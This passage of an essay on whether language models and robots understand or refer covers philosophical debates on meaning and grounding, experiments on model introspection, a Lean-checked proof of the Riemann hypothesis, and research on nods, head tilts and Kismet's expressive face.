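Keshet also argues that training rewards a model for capturing statistical patterns in language, not for truth or understanding. This is true of next-token prediction, but we can't infer from this what a network has to learn to predict well. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals for reproducing rather than for knowing things, but some of them came to know a lot about their environment.

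### Postage stamps and coconuts

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus eavesdrops on two people's conversation until it can use their words correctly. It has never encountered the things they talk about, so its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it find one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that this assumes that meaning depends on reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of clear glass, or one larger than a house, without having considered such stamps before. What makes something a postage stamp is roughly that someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter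 to have the letter delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that a concept gets most of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. The concept of a stamp, for example, is related to payment and delivery. On this view, a language model whose internal states are related in the right ways has part of the meaning of "stamp", and the octopus has part of the meaning of "coconut".

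This explains why language models can learn so much from text, since the people who wrote it had the concepts and their writing reflects how the concepts are connected. But the same pattern of relations can fit different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of "and". A sentence that joins two others with "and" is true only when both are true. A lamp wired to light only when two switches are both on has the same pattern, but it doesn't mean anything. Similarly, if someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout all the text in the world, the relations among the words would stay the same, so a reader couldn't tell from those relations which hand was which.

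Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, because they count reference as one part of the conceptual role of some words. Reference is an important part of that role for words such as "rain", and a theory of meaning has to explain where the reference comes from.

### How a model could refer to Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) look to a word's history to explain what it refers to. They imagine a student called Luke who reads one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and repeats the claim in a text message. The claim is false because Kurt Gödel proved this. Although Luke's only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel, he has still said something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same words in the sand, they would have said nothing.

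According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, people who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, partly because they defer to people who can. The text used to train a language model also has this kind of history. So the fact that the model receives only the shapes of words doesn't show that its words can't refer, although whether it belongs to the community in the right way remains open.

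Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that such an intention may be necessary, but say it can be no more elaborate than a child's. Suppose a user tells a model that she has an aardvark named Napoleon, and the model then keeps the animal's diet separate from the emperor's campaigns. It has drawn the distinction that Kripke used the intention to explain, whether or not it has anything we would call an intention.

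Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and eventually he sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would agree that his words refer to things he has never perceived. The example shows that a speaker doesn't need to have seen or touched what he talks about. It helps less in deciding whether a model is such a speaker, because Izzy is human and presumably wants to get out.

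### Meaningful words without a speaker who understands

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. Grindrod develops this distinction by separating theories of how a thought or perception comes to be about something from theories of what it takes to use a sentence meaningfully. Grindrod thinks that language models don't meet the conditions for having meaningful mental states but may still use language meaningfully.

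A parrot that squawks "The train is late" makes the sounds of an English sentence but doesn't tell anyone about a train. A passenger who says the same sentence says something meaningful and normally believes it. When a station loudspeaker plays the sentence, the announcement is also meaningful and may be false, though the loudspeaker has no thoughts about trains. The intentions of the railway staff who planned the announcement could explain its meaning. Grindrod makes the more surprising claim that a sentence can be used meaningfully even if nobody planned it and the system that produced it has no thoughts.

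Grindrod supports this with two theories of language. Gareth Evans described a naming practice as a body of information that a community associates with a name. He called people producers if they know the named person or thing directly and can add to the information, and consumers if they rely on what others have passed on. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model would be a consumer of every name it uses. Evans thought speakers must intend to take part in a naming practice, but Grindrod proposes a version of his theory without that requirement.

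Ruth Millikan, who proposed the other theory, holds that words survive because using them serves both speakers and hearers, and that a new use of a word has meaning if this function helps to explain why the word has appeared again. The function does not explain why ants trace a word in the sand, but Grindrod argues that it helps to explain a language model's output, because training makes the model sensitive to the circumstances in which people have found each word useful. A crude program that chose each word by looking only at the one before it would miss most of those circumstances.

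If Grindrod is right, the robot's "yes" can be a true answer to "Is it raining?" even if nothing in the robot is about rain except by derivation. Because the word's meaning is derived, a meaningful answer doesn't show that the robot understood the question. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call seeing a mind in fluent language "linguistic pareidolia" and compare it to seeing faces in clouds. They add that such judgements aren't always wrong.

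Grindrod leaves open one serious difficulty about how a model could use words such as "that", whose reference depends on the situation. A person can settle what "that" means by pointing or looking. A model that receives only text usually can't, but a robot with a camera and an arm is better equipped to do so.

### Feedback, pictures and robot arms

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend a stronger position than Grindrod's, arguing that some language models have internal states with meaning of their own. They do not claim that the models understand anything. Their argument concerns referential grounding, which makes a state about something in the world. They distinguish it from links between words and sensations, links among words, shared understanding between speakers, and links to stored knowledge. For a state to have referential grounding, they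 require that it carry information about the thing and that its history have given it the function of carrying that information.

Text can meet the first condition, because what people write about the world carries information about it. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts tokens succeeds or fails by matching text.

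Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can supply the missing function. People rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, partly on truthfulness. A second network learns to predict their rankings, and training adjusts the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. In their view, this gives the model the function of making true statements, so a false statement fails to meet a standard that concerns the world.

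Grindrod objects that this final stage of training is relatively minor, since models could already produce impressive text without it. But the stage can change the function of a model's states without making the model more fluent. A better objection is that raters reward what they believe. If they all accept the same myth about the weather, training will favour the myth, just as mislabelled photographs would train a cup detector to respond to bowls. A standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs, would be more convincing. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem is still unsolved.

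Adding images does not automatically ground a language model. CLIP, a system that learns to match images with their captions, does not have the function of representing the world correctly, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, because its training rewards only correct pairings. Keshet also denies that images ground a model, arguing that models that combine text with images or sound often rely too heavily on text and describe things that are not there. That is a fault in particular systems, and better ones might not have it.

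Connecting a model to a robot is not enough either. In the SayCan project, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. If the robot drops the apple, the failure does not change the model, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's actions do not ground the model. They contrast this with an agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in a three-dimensional virtual world. As the agent looked at each unfamiliar object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax." The researchers then moved the objects around and told the agent to pick up a dax, rewarding it only if it chose correctly. Its use of "dax" therefore depended on success with the object, although the object was virtual.

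In a later post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have become more multimodal and are more often built into systems that use tools. These changes can connect a system to its present surroundings, which is a separate matter from what its words mean. Text from the internet may connect the word "rain" with rain, but the household robot can't use that text to find out whether it is raining this afternoon. If the robot's answer depends on drops on the window, the answer carries information about the present weather. Without such a link, a robot might use the word correctly and still be guessing about the weather.

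### Looking for content inside a model

The theories disagree about what gives a state its meaning, but they can all use evidence about which states a model has. In one experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3, a model trained only on text, how some colour names corresponded to amounts of red, green and blue. It then did well on colour names they had held back. Other researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and there is converging evidence that it developed an internal record of the board.

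Researchers often find such records with a probe, a small network trained to read some property from a model's vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also draws on evidence that states associated with particular entities, facts and emotions affect what models produce. Rhee regards this as indirect support for a limited, derivative kind of reference inherited from human language, but not for the kind of reference humans have.

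Researchers can test whether a state has an effect by changing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they inserted a pattern associated with a concept into a model's internal activity. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it detected an injected thought. For comparison, they also ran trials without an injection. In one trial, they injected the concept "all caps" into Claude Opus 4.1, and the model reported an injected thought and identified it. It did so before the injection had affected its text in a way that could have revealed the concept, so it was not simply reading its own output. Opus 4.1 succeeded only some of the time, and some other models succeeded less often.

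Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of the model Qwen-32B. By default the model denied that anything had happened. But when they decoded the activity of its intermediate layers as if it were output, they found clear signs of detection, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts they had injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect answers would carry about 3.17 bits if all nine concepts were equally common, so the model had some information about the concept but was far from identifying it reliably.

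A model might therefore detect that something has changed without identifying what. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores detecting an injection separately from naming the concept, and the title of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) states that models' introspection does not extend to content. The wording of the question may also encourage a particular answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks models to choose between two numbered answers and adds another control condition to the original design.

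These experiments are better evidence about whether a report reflects an internal state than about whether that state has original meaning. The researchers produced a state and found that the report sometimes depended on it, much as an engineer might change the score in the robot's speech recogniser and watch its neck. They labelled the state "all caps", but it would have had the same effects under any other label. It occurred without any capitalised text to cause it, much as a bacterium's compass responds to a bar magnet. A teleosemanticist could call this an error if training had given the state the function of indicating capitals, but the experiments do not show that it had.

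There is also reason to distrust a model's statements about itself. Qwen-32B's answers changed greatly after it received one document, and its denials were often wrong. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats self-reports as weak evidence. The household robot's owner would therefore learn little if it told her that it understood her, or that it understood nothing.

### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

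On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no paper accompanied the proof. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirming that the code compiled, that it proved the statement experts had already vetted, and that several independent checkers accepted it. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

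If understanding means competence, it is no longer reasonable to deny that a language model can understand advanced mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of expert-guided work with Claude, so Alpöge deserves part of the credit, but his guidance does not account for what the model contributed.

A further question is whether the model has states that are about prime numbers. Lean's checker correctly checks all 17 million lines by applying formal rules, and nobody thinks it understands primes. Finding a proof is different from checking one, because almost none of the possible next steps lead to a proof. Something in the search had to distinguish promising approaches from useless ones, and states that do this reliably work in some ways like thoughts about the problem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes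 a similar ability, using information appropriately across many tasks, as functional understanding, but denies that models have the embodied, experiential understanding that people have.

Mathematics is also where conceptual role theories are most plausible. Nobody has seen or touched a prime number, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that for logical words such as "and", the right structure may be all that meaning requires. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence of thoughts about primes than of thoughts about rain, and a model could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without having any information about the weather outside.

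*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) identifies intentionality with a finite structure that produces correct and independent outputs over some domain. On this view, current language models have intentionality, and there is no difference between original and derived intentionality. But a desk adding machine also seems to have such a structure for addition, so it would have intentionality too. The definition also relies on competent people to judge which outputs are correct, so it does not explain how a machine could have its own standard of correctness.

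Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the proof has only "ersatz meaning". On their account, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced a model's output and choose the interpretation that will teach them the most. This is plausible for an ambiguous sentence about bats, but less so for the proof. Nobody has to interpret the code charitably for Lean to accept it, and nobody is likely to have read all of it. Lean's conventions fix what each line means. If conventions are enough, Grindrod is right that an output can have meaning without an intention behind it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might say instead that Alpöge supplied the intention by publishing the file as Lean code. But then a manufacturer who sells an English-speaking robot could supply the intention behind many of its sentences, and those sentences would have meaning too.

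A sceptic can avoid this problem by accepting that the words have meaning and denying only that the model has original intentionality or conscious understanding. No proof could refute this view, and it may be true. But the sceptic can no longer cite the model's mistakes as evidence for the view, because they have ruled out the model's successes as evidence against it. Knowing whether a machine "understands" in this sense also doesn't help people predict what it will do.

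## When is a nod, a look or a head tilt evidence of understanding?

People learn to interpret nods and puzzled looks from one another long before they meet a robot. Knowing why a person's nod or head tilt can be evidence of anything helps us decide what a robot's head tilt is evidence of.

### Spots, bus bells and frowns

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. A child's spots mean measles in the natural sense, because nobody can say that the spots meant measles but the child didn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full in the nonnatural sense, because a passenger can say that the rings meant this even though the conductor had made a mistake and there were still seats.

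Grice's account of nonnatural meaning requires speakers to intend their audience to believe something and to rely on the audience recognising that intention. Intending to produce the belief is not enough. If I leave a man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect him, I don't mean anything by the handkerchief. Being open about the intention is not enough either. A child who feels faint may let her mother see how pale she is, but her pallor would have worried her mother anyway. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else with drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing could be a doodle, and it informs him only if he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

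By this standard, a blush has natural meaning. People do not blush to get others to recognise an intention, and if heat caused the blush, it did not mean embarrassment. A frown can have either kind of meaning. Grice says that a spontaneous frown is a natural sign of displeasure, whereas a deliberate one conveys displeasure only if the onlooker thinks it was intended to. An actor practising in front of a mirror also frowns deliberately, but someone who knows she is practising would not conclude that she is annoyed. A deliberate nod to a speaker is more like the bus bell. It means "yes" or "go on" by convention, and a listener who has understood nothing can still produce it.

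Eye contact and greetings can also signal that a person intends to communicate, according to *Shared Knowledge in Human-Robot Interaction* (Miraglia, Di Dio and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports an experiment in which 18-month-old infants watched a woman react with pleasure to one object and displeasure to another. If she had addressed the infants first, they tended to offer the object she liked to a different woman too, as if they had learned something about the object and not just about her taste. Eye contact of this kind is evidence that someone wants to communicate, but not that they understand what others say to them.

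If the household robot's designers give its head tilt a fixed meaning such as "please wait", that meaning is nonnatural in Grice's sense. The robot need not intend anything by the tilt. A red traffic light likewise means "stop", although Grice observes that it would be odd to say somebody meant this by the change of light. Whether the tilt is also a natural sign of something in the robot depends on what causes it.

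### Establishing that someone has understood

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not succeeded in asking his question until he and Barbara had established what he had said. They call this process grounding. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. This sense of grounding is unrelated to connecting symbols to the world. The evidence only has to be good enough for the purpose, so a listener can nod during a holiday story but should repeat the dose of a medicine aloud.

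Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of evidence of understanding. Listeners nod or say "uh huh", and by passing up the chance to ask for clarification, they imply that they think they have understood. They also reply appropriately, and they keep paying attention, which speakers judge partly from the listeners' gaze. If listeners turn away or look puzzled, the speaker has reason to think he has lost them.

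An appropriate reply is usually better evidence than a nod because it shows how the listener interpreted the words. Clark and Brennan quote a scene in which Miss Dimple asks Chico Marx, "Where can I get a hold of you?" and he replies that he is very ticklish. He thought he had understood, so a nod would have been sincere, but she would not have discovered the misunderstanding from it.

Such mistakes are hard to detect from outside. *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues* (Wang, Türk and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 conversations in which one person explained a board game to another. Afterwards the listeners watched the recordings and said where they had understood, partly understood, not understood or misunderstood. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these reports. The best classifier did worst on misunderstanding,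 which they suggest is partly because there were fewer examples of it and because people may not realise at the time that they have misunderstood. The listeners' later reports would also leave out any misunderstanding they never noticed.

### Listeners who were counting words

A listener's responses vary in how closely they fit what the speaker is saying. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) distinguished generic responses, such as nods and "mhm", from specific ones, such as wincing at an injury or supplying the speaker's next phrase. A nod suits almost any story, but a look of fear fits only a frightening moment. The study tested the distinction on 63 pairs of strangers, in which one person told the other about a narrow escape.

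In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, one group of listeners just listened, a second prepared to summarise the story, and a third prepared to retell it in detail. A fourth group counted the days until Christmas while the narrator spoke. The three attentive groups responded at similar rates, averaging 13.3 generic and about 3.8 specific responses in the first minute. The counting group averaged 6.1 generic and 0.3 specific responses. Preparing to retell the story was demanding, but it did not suppress responses, presumably because it required people to follow the story.

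Counting days might have made listeners ignore the narrator, and the narrators knew about the task, so they may not have tried very hard. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, the distracted listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t". This task required them to listen closely to the words without following the story, and the narrators did not know about it. Specific responses fell from 2.21 a minute to 0.08, while generic responses fell only to about 80% of their normal rate.

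Narrators also told their stories worse when their listeners were distracted. In the first experiment, people who could see only the narrator rated the storytelling 3.10 out of 5 with attentive listeners and 2.15 with distracted ones, although the plots were equally promising. In the second, Bavelas and colleagues counted faults in the endings, such as stopping abruptly or explaining why the danger had been serious. Out of a possible three faults, the average was 0.4 with attentive listeners and 2.25 with distracted ones. One skilful narrator described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot. His listener gave a slight nod and a smile, and he rambled on, at one point saying, "I don't know how exciting that is."

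The missing winces and gasps may have spoiled the stories, but the experiments do not prove it. A badly told story also gives a listener less to wince at, and Bavelas and colleagues could not separate the two effects. They also found no statistically significant difference between the effects of distraction on the two kinds of response, perhaps because the sample was small. They warn against treating nods as a sign of inattention, since nods were the most common response among attentive listeners too. *The Distracted Ear* (Boudin and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 30 pairs, found that more specific responses went with better storytelling when the listener was attending normally, but with worse storytelling when the listener was distracted. A response that looks specific may not help if it doesn't fit the story.

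### Ambiguous tilts and feigned attention

Even in people, a head tilt has no single meaning. Hládek and Seeber (2025), in *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise*, noted in their scheme for labelling movements that a tilt can convey interest, uncertainty, attentiveness or a question, depending on the context. They wrote this as a definition for annotators, and their experiment had only eight participants, but it matches everyday experience. Listeners also tilt their heads much less often than they nod. Malisz, Włodarczak and colleagues (2016), in *The ALICO corpus*, recorded people listening to holiday stories. Nods made up 69% of the listeners' head gestures and tilts only 4%, not counting tilts within longer sequences of movements.

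Malisz and colleagues asked three annotators whether each "mhm" or "okay" showed that the listener had heard, understood or agreed, or whether it expressed an attitude such as surprise. Even taking the conversation into account, all three agreed on only about a third of the cases. Timing can make a signal less ambiguous. The robot in *Explorations in Engagement for Humans and Robots*, by Sidner, Lee and colleagues, counts a person's nod as understanding only if it comes when a response is due.

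Gaze alone is weak evidence of understanding. Wang and colleagues found only a very small relationship between how much listeners' gaze varied and the understanding they later reported. Their best classifier was right about 77% of the time when it used only the words spoken, and about 82% when they added gaze and two measures of how complex or predictable the language was. Türk, Lazarov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability of understanding in explanatory interactions based on multimodal cues*, could distinguish understanding from non-understanding using a wider range of cues from the voice, face, head, hands and torso. But people varied so much, as when one person frowns in confusion and another in concentration, that the results may not generalise well.

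People also pretend to listen. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 participants, whose minds wandered from the conversation 24% of the time. Speakers often thought their partners were listening when they were not, and outside observers also overestimated how attentive listeners were. Collins and colleagues think this is partly because attentive and inattentive listeners behave similarly.

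That seems to conflict with the large differences that Bavelas and colleagues found, but the results can both hold if inattention changes a listener's responses in ways that speakers often miss. Someone whose mind wanders can return to the conversation every few seconds and pick up enough to respond sensibly, which is much harder while checking every word for a "t". Bavelas and colleagues also had trained analysts count responses from recordings, whereas a speaker has to judge the listener while thinking of what to say next. These results are about pretending to pay attention, though a student who nods through a lecture she can't follow is doing something similar.

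### What makes a signal hard to fake

If a listener can gain by faking a signal, the speaker needs a reason to trust it. Biologists and economists have studied the same problem in animals and markets. A signal can be reliable because faking it would do the faker more harm than good. A ten-year guarantee costs a company little if its kettles last and a ruinous amount if they soon break, so buyers can treat it as evidence of quality. A signal can also be reliable because it is physically linked to what it indicates. A large male toad's size gives it a deeper croak, which a small one can't easily imitate.

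People can easily nod whether or not they have understood. A nod is often reliable anyway, because the listener may have nothing to gain by pretending. Someone asking for directions, for example, wants to reach the station. Pretending may also lose the listener trust later. If an apprentice nods through the instructions for a saw and then ruins the wood, people will stop trusting his nods. Neither reason for honesty applies at a dull party, where the listener wants to seem polite and nobody will test her on the story.

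Most people can't blush at will, so a blush has the kind of physical link that a nod lacks. This makes a blush hard to fake, but it doesn't show which state caused it, because anger and exercise also redden the face. A well-timed wince is hard to fake because a listener has to follow the story to know when to wince. That would explain why specific responses, such as wincing, almost disappeared when people were counting words.

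These safeguards do not automatically apply to robots. A motor can make a robot nod as easily after nonsense as after a clear instruction, and a red lamp can make it blush on command. A company may want the robot to look attentive whether or not it is processing anything. Designers can physically link the nod to speech recognition by making the neck respond to the recogniser's score, but they can remove that link in the next software update.

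How much a robot's wince shows about its understanding depends on what triggers it. If the robot winces whenever it hears the word "crash", it will react correctly to many stories about cars, but it will also wince when someone describes a crash diet. If it winces at the right moments in many unfamiliar stories, including ones without any alarming words, something in the robot must be tracking what happens in the stories. That would be evidence of competence, but not of feeling anything about the people in them.

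### How much should a head tilt change someone's mind?

Most signals provide some evidence but are not conclusive. The usual measure of their strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a woman is explaining a route to a man, and before looking at him she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he is confused. He tilts his head with probability 0.6 when he is confused and 0.2 when he is not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. In 100 such moments, he would be confused in 30 and tilt his head in 18 of those. He would also tilt it in 14 of the other 70. So he would be confused for 18 of the 32 tilts, and she should raise her probability from 0.3 to about 0.56 when she sees one.

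Multiplying odds gives the same answer. A probability of 0.3 gives odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56. If he doesn't tilt his head, she should lower her estimate to about 0.18, because he would be lost in only 12 of the 68 moments without a tilt. The starting probability also matters. If the route were simple enough that his chance of being lost was only 0.05, the same tilt would raise it to just 0.14.

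The response rates in the second experiment by Bavelas and colleagues give a rough idea of the ratios for real listeners. Attentive listeners made generic responses about 1.25 times as often as distracted ones. If a speaker begins with a probability of 0.7 that someone is following the story, a nod should raise it only to about 0.74. For specific responses the ratio is about 28, although the published averages suggest that a single listener made all the specific responses in the distracted group, so the true figure could be very different. Even a ratio of 10 would raise the speaker's probability from 0.7 to 0.96. The speaker learns much less from the absence of a wince, since attentive listeners made only about two specific responses a minute.

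Suppose the household robot tilts its head after every question. The tilt has a probability of 1 whether or not the robot has stopped following the conversation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If its owner began with a probability of 0.3, she should stay at 0.3 after seeing the tilt, however many times it is repeated. If she treats the tilt as she would a person's, she will wrongly arrive at 0.56. Once she learns how the robot works, she should return to 0.3. This is a more modest correction than the one Searle expected, since he thought that people who discovered a robot's program would stop believing it had a mind.

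A different robot tilts its head with probability 0.8 when its speech recognition has failed and 0.2 otherwise. If recognition fails on 30 of 100 questions, the robot will tilt its head after 24 of those and 14 of the other 70. A tilt therefore raises the probability that recognition failed from 0.3 to about 0.63. This tilt is stronger evidence than the man's because it is four times as likely after a failure as after a success, and the owner would be sensible to repeat her question.

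The head tilt is evidence that speech recognition failed, but the robot need not be puzzled when that happens. The recogniser may have failed because a lorry drove past, and nothing else in the robot may have registered a problem. The robot could also transcribe "Is it raining?" perfectly but be unable to work out what the owner wants, and its head would then usually stay still. If the robot also blinks and says "hmm" whenever it tilts its head, the blink and the "hmm" give the owner no further evidence, because the three signals always occur together.

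The tilt also cannot show whether the recogniser's score has original intentionality, because the robot would be just as likely to tilt its head if the score had only derived intentionality.

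## How are a robot's expressions produced, and what do they track?

A robot's head tilt is evidence only of things that make the tilt more or less likely, so interpreting it requires knowing what moves the neck. Observers can easily guess wrong from the outside. In the 1990s, MIT researchers building a humanoid robot called Cog once ran its arm and vision programs together, although the two exchanged no information. The arm repeatedly reached and grasped, while the eyes and head turned towards anything that moved. In *Sociable Machines*, Breazeal (2000) recalls wiggling an eraser on the table. The eyes followed it, the arm grabbed and missed, and to an onlooker Cog seemed to be playing a game of trying to pick it up. The eye movements did depend on the eraser, but the arm would have kept grabbing even if the table had been empty.

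### Gestures with nothing behind them

In many experiments, a hidden person operates the robot, or a programmer scripts the timing of each gesture in advance. In *Explanation through behavior*, Belkaid regards moving beyond these methods as one of the main challenges for the field. The operator's choice of gestures depends on what the operator thinks, while scripted gestures depend only on how far the script has run. A robot scripted to tilt its head one second after every question on a list will do so even if its microphone is broken.

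Designers can craft a robot's gesture carefully without connecting it to anything else in the robot. In *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction*, Leusmann, Villa and colleagues (2024) wanted to make a robot arm look curious. Sixteen people acted out responses to eight prompts with their own bodies and then posed the arm to match. This produced 128 movements, which the researchers sorted into 13 expressions. Another 260 people watched videos of these and said what they thought the arm was expressing. This procedure can show that a movement looks curious, but the result would be the same whether or not the arm had any program for exploring unfamiliar objects.

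A movement that nobody designed as a signal can also depend closely on an internal state. A mobile robot called Fetch turns in a circle to reset its navigation system when it can't determine its location. Holthaus, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report in *Communicative Robot Signals* that people interpreted this turn as confusion or extra care. They classify it as honest but unintended, and see a risk of misunderstanding. Yet the people who saw confusion were nearly right, because the robot was lost, and they would have been wrong only if they thought it felt bewildered.

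### Kismet's drives and emotions

The best-known attempt to connect a robot's face to its internal state is Kismet, which Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues built at MIT in the late 1990s. Kismet was a head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with movable eyes, neck, ears, eyebrows, eyelids, lips and jaw. Its program had variables named after drives and emotions. In *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, Breazeal (2003) puts these words in quotation marks when she uses them by analogy with animals and people.

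The robot has three drives, for company, toys and rest. The drive for company is a number that stays in a middle range while a person interacts with the robot at a comfortable distance. If nobody is there, the number drifts into a range that Breazeal calls under-stimulated. If the person comes too close or moves too fast, it drifts the other way, into the overwhelmed range.

The drives affect how the program classifies what the cameras detect. If the drive for toys is in control, the program classifies a gently moving toy as desired. If the drive for company is in control, it classifies the same toy as undesired, or as a threat if the toy is very close and moving fast. Each classification has three numbers between −1250 and 1250, for arousal, valence (how favourable the thing is) and stance (whether to approach or withdraw). The designers gave a threatening toy an arousal of 1200, a valence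 of −1000 and a stance of −1000.

Kismet had a separate process for each emotion, such as fear, joy or sorrow, and each one responded to numbers that fit its profile. Fear's profile was high arousal, negative valence and withdrawal. A process's activation was the strength of this fit, plus a constant that made the emotion easier to trigger, plus a bonus if the emotion was already active, minus an amount that grew with time. The process with the highest activation controlled the face. An earlier version averaged all the numbers, but then tiredness and a threatening toy could cancel out to neutral arousal, and the robot failed to protect itself.

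The winning process sent its three numbers to the motors, where the program used them to blend nine stored postures of the face. The contribution from arousal was

αP_high + (1 − α)P_low

where P_high is a surprised face, P_low is a tired one, and α rises from 0 to 1 with arousal. If α is 0.75, three-quarters of the blend comes from the surprised face and one-quarter from the tired one. The program added similar blends for valence and stance, and mixed in special postures for anger, fear and disgust when the numbers came close to those emotions. Arousal also straightened the neck, and a withdrawing stance pulled the head back. In Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, Breazeal says that the behaviour "is not canned" but computed, and this description is fair.

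In *How to build robots that make friends and influence people*, Breazeal and Scassellati plotted the variables of an early version of Kismet alongside its movements during a session of about 50 seconds. Kismet began with a sad face while its eyes searched for a toy. Someone presented a toy after about 13 seconds, and by 20 seconds the toy had satisfied Kismet's drive for toys. The person kept moving it back and forth, and at about 35 seconds the stimulation became excessive. Kismet's face turned displeased and then fearful, and at 44 seconds its head turned away. This was a single session, but the face changed along with the variables, as one would expect from the program's design.

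Breazeal describes Kismet's face as a "window into its underlying affective assessment". Breazeal and Scassellati say that a social robot has to make people believe it has beliefs, desires and intentions. A face could follow the robot's internal variables without convincing people of this, and a scripted face might convince them without following any variables. Breazeal asked 17 people, most of them 12-year-olds, to match photographs of Kismet's expressions to a list of ten labels. They chose the intended label 47% of the time for fear and 83% for sorrow. This tested whether people could name the expressions, not whether the expressions matched the robot's internal variables.

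### The man who apologised

*Can a Robot Smile?* (Proudfoot, 2013) quotes a report of a man who deliberately put his face very close to Kismet's. The robot drew back with an annoyed face and voice. The man immediately pushed his chair back about three feet and apologised.

Kismet's withdrawal compensated for the narrow field of view of the cameras in its eyes, which could take in only part of a face at close range. In *That Certain Look*, Breazeal and Fitzpatrick explain that drawing back gained a little distance by itself and more by prompting the person to back away too, an effect they call social amplification. Similarly, Kismet called to people who were too far away for the cameras to pick up their faces clearly, and looked irritated when something moved almost too fast for its tracking program to follow.

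The man was right to move, because he was too close for the cameras and this had triggered the annoyed face. But nothing in the program's description suggests that it could represent rudeness or accept an apology. Whether Kismet's face really expressed annoyance, or really smiled, is a separate question.

Kismet also reacted to people's tone of voice, looking pleased when praised and sad when scolded. In *Regulation and Entrainment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Breazeal describes a program that sorted speech into praise, scolding, calls for attention, soothing and neutral speech. It learned from 726 recordings of two women and used only pitch and loudness, not words. Soothing speech is quiet, for example, and praise often has an exaggerated rise and fall in pitch. The step that separated praise from calls for attention was right only about 70% of the time, and Breazeal remarks that this distinction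 is very difficult to make well without considering what people say.

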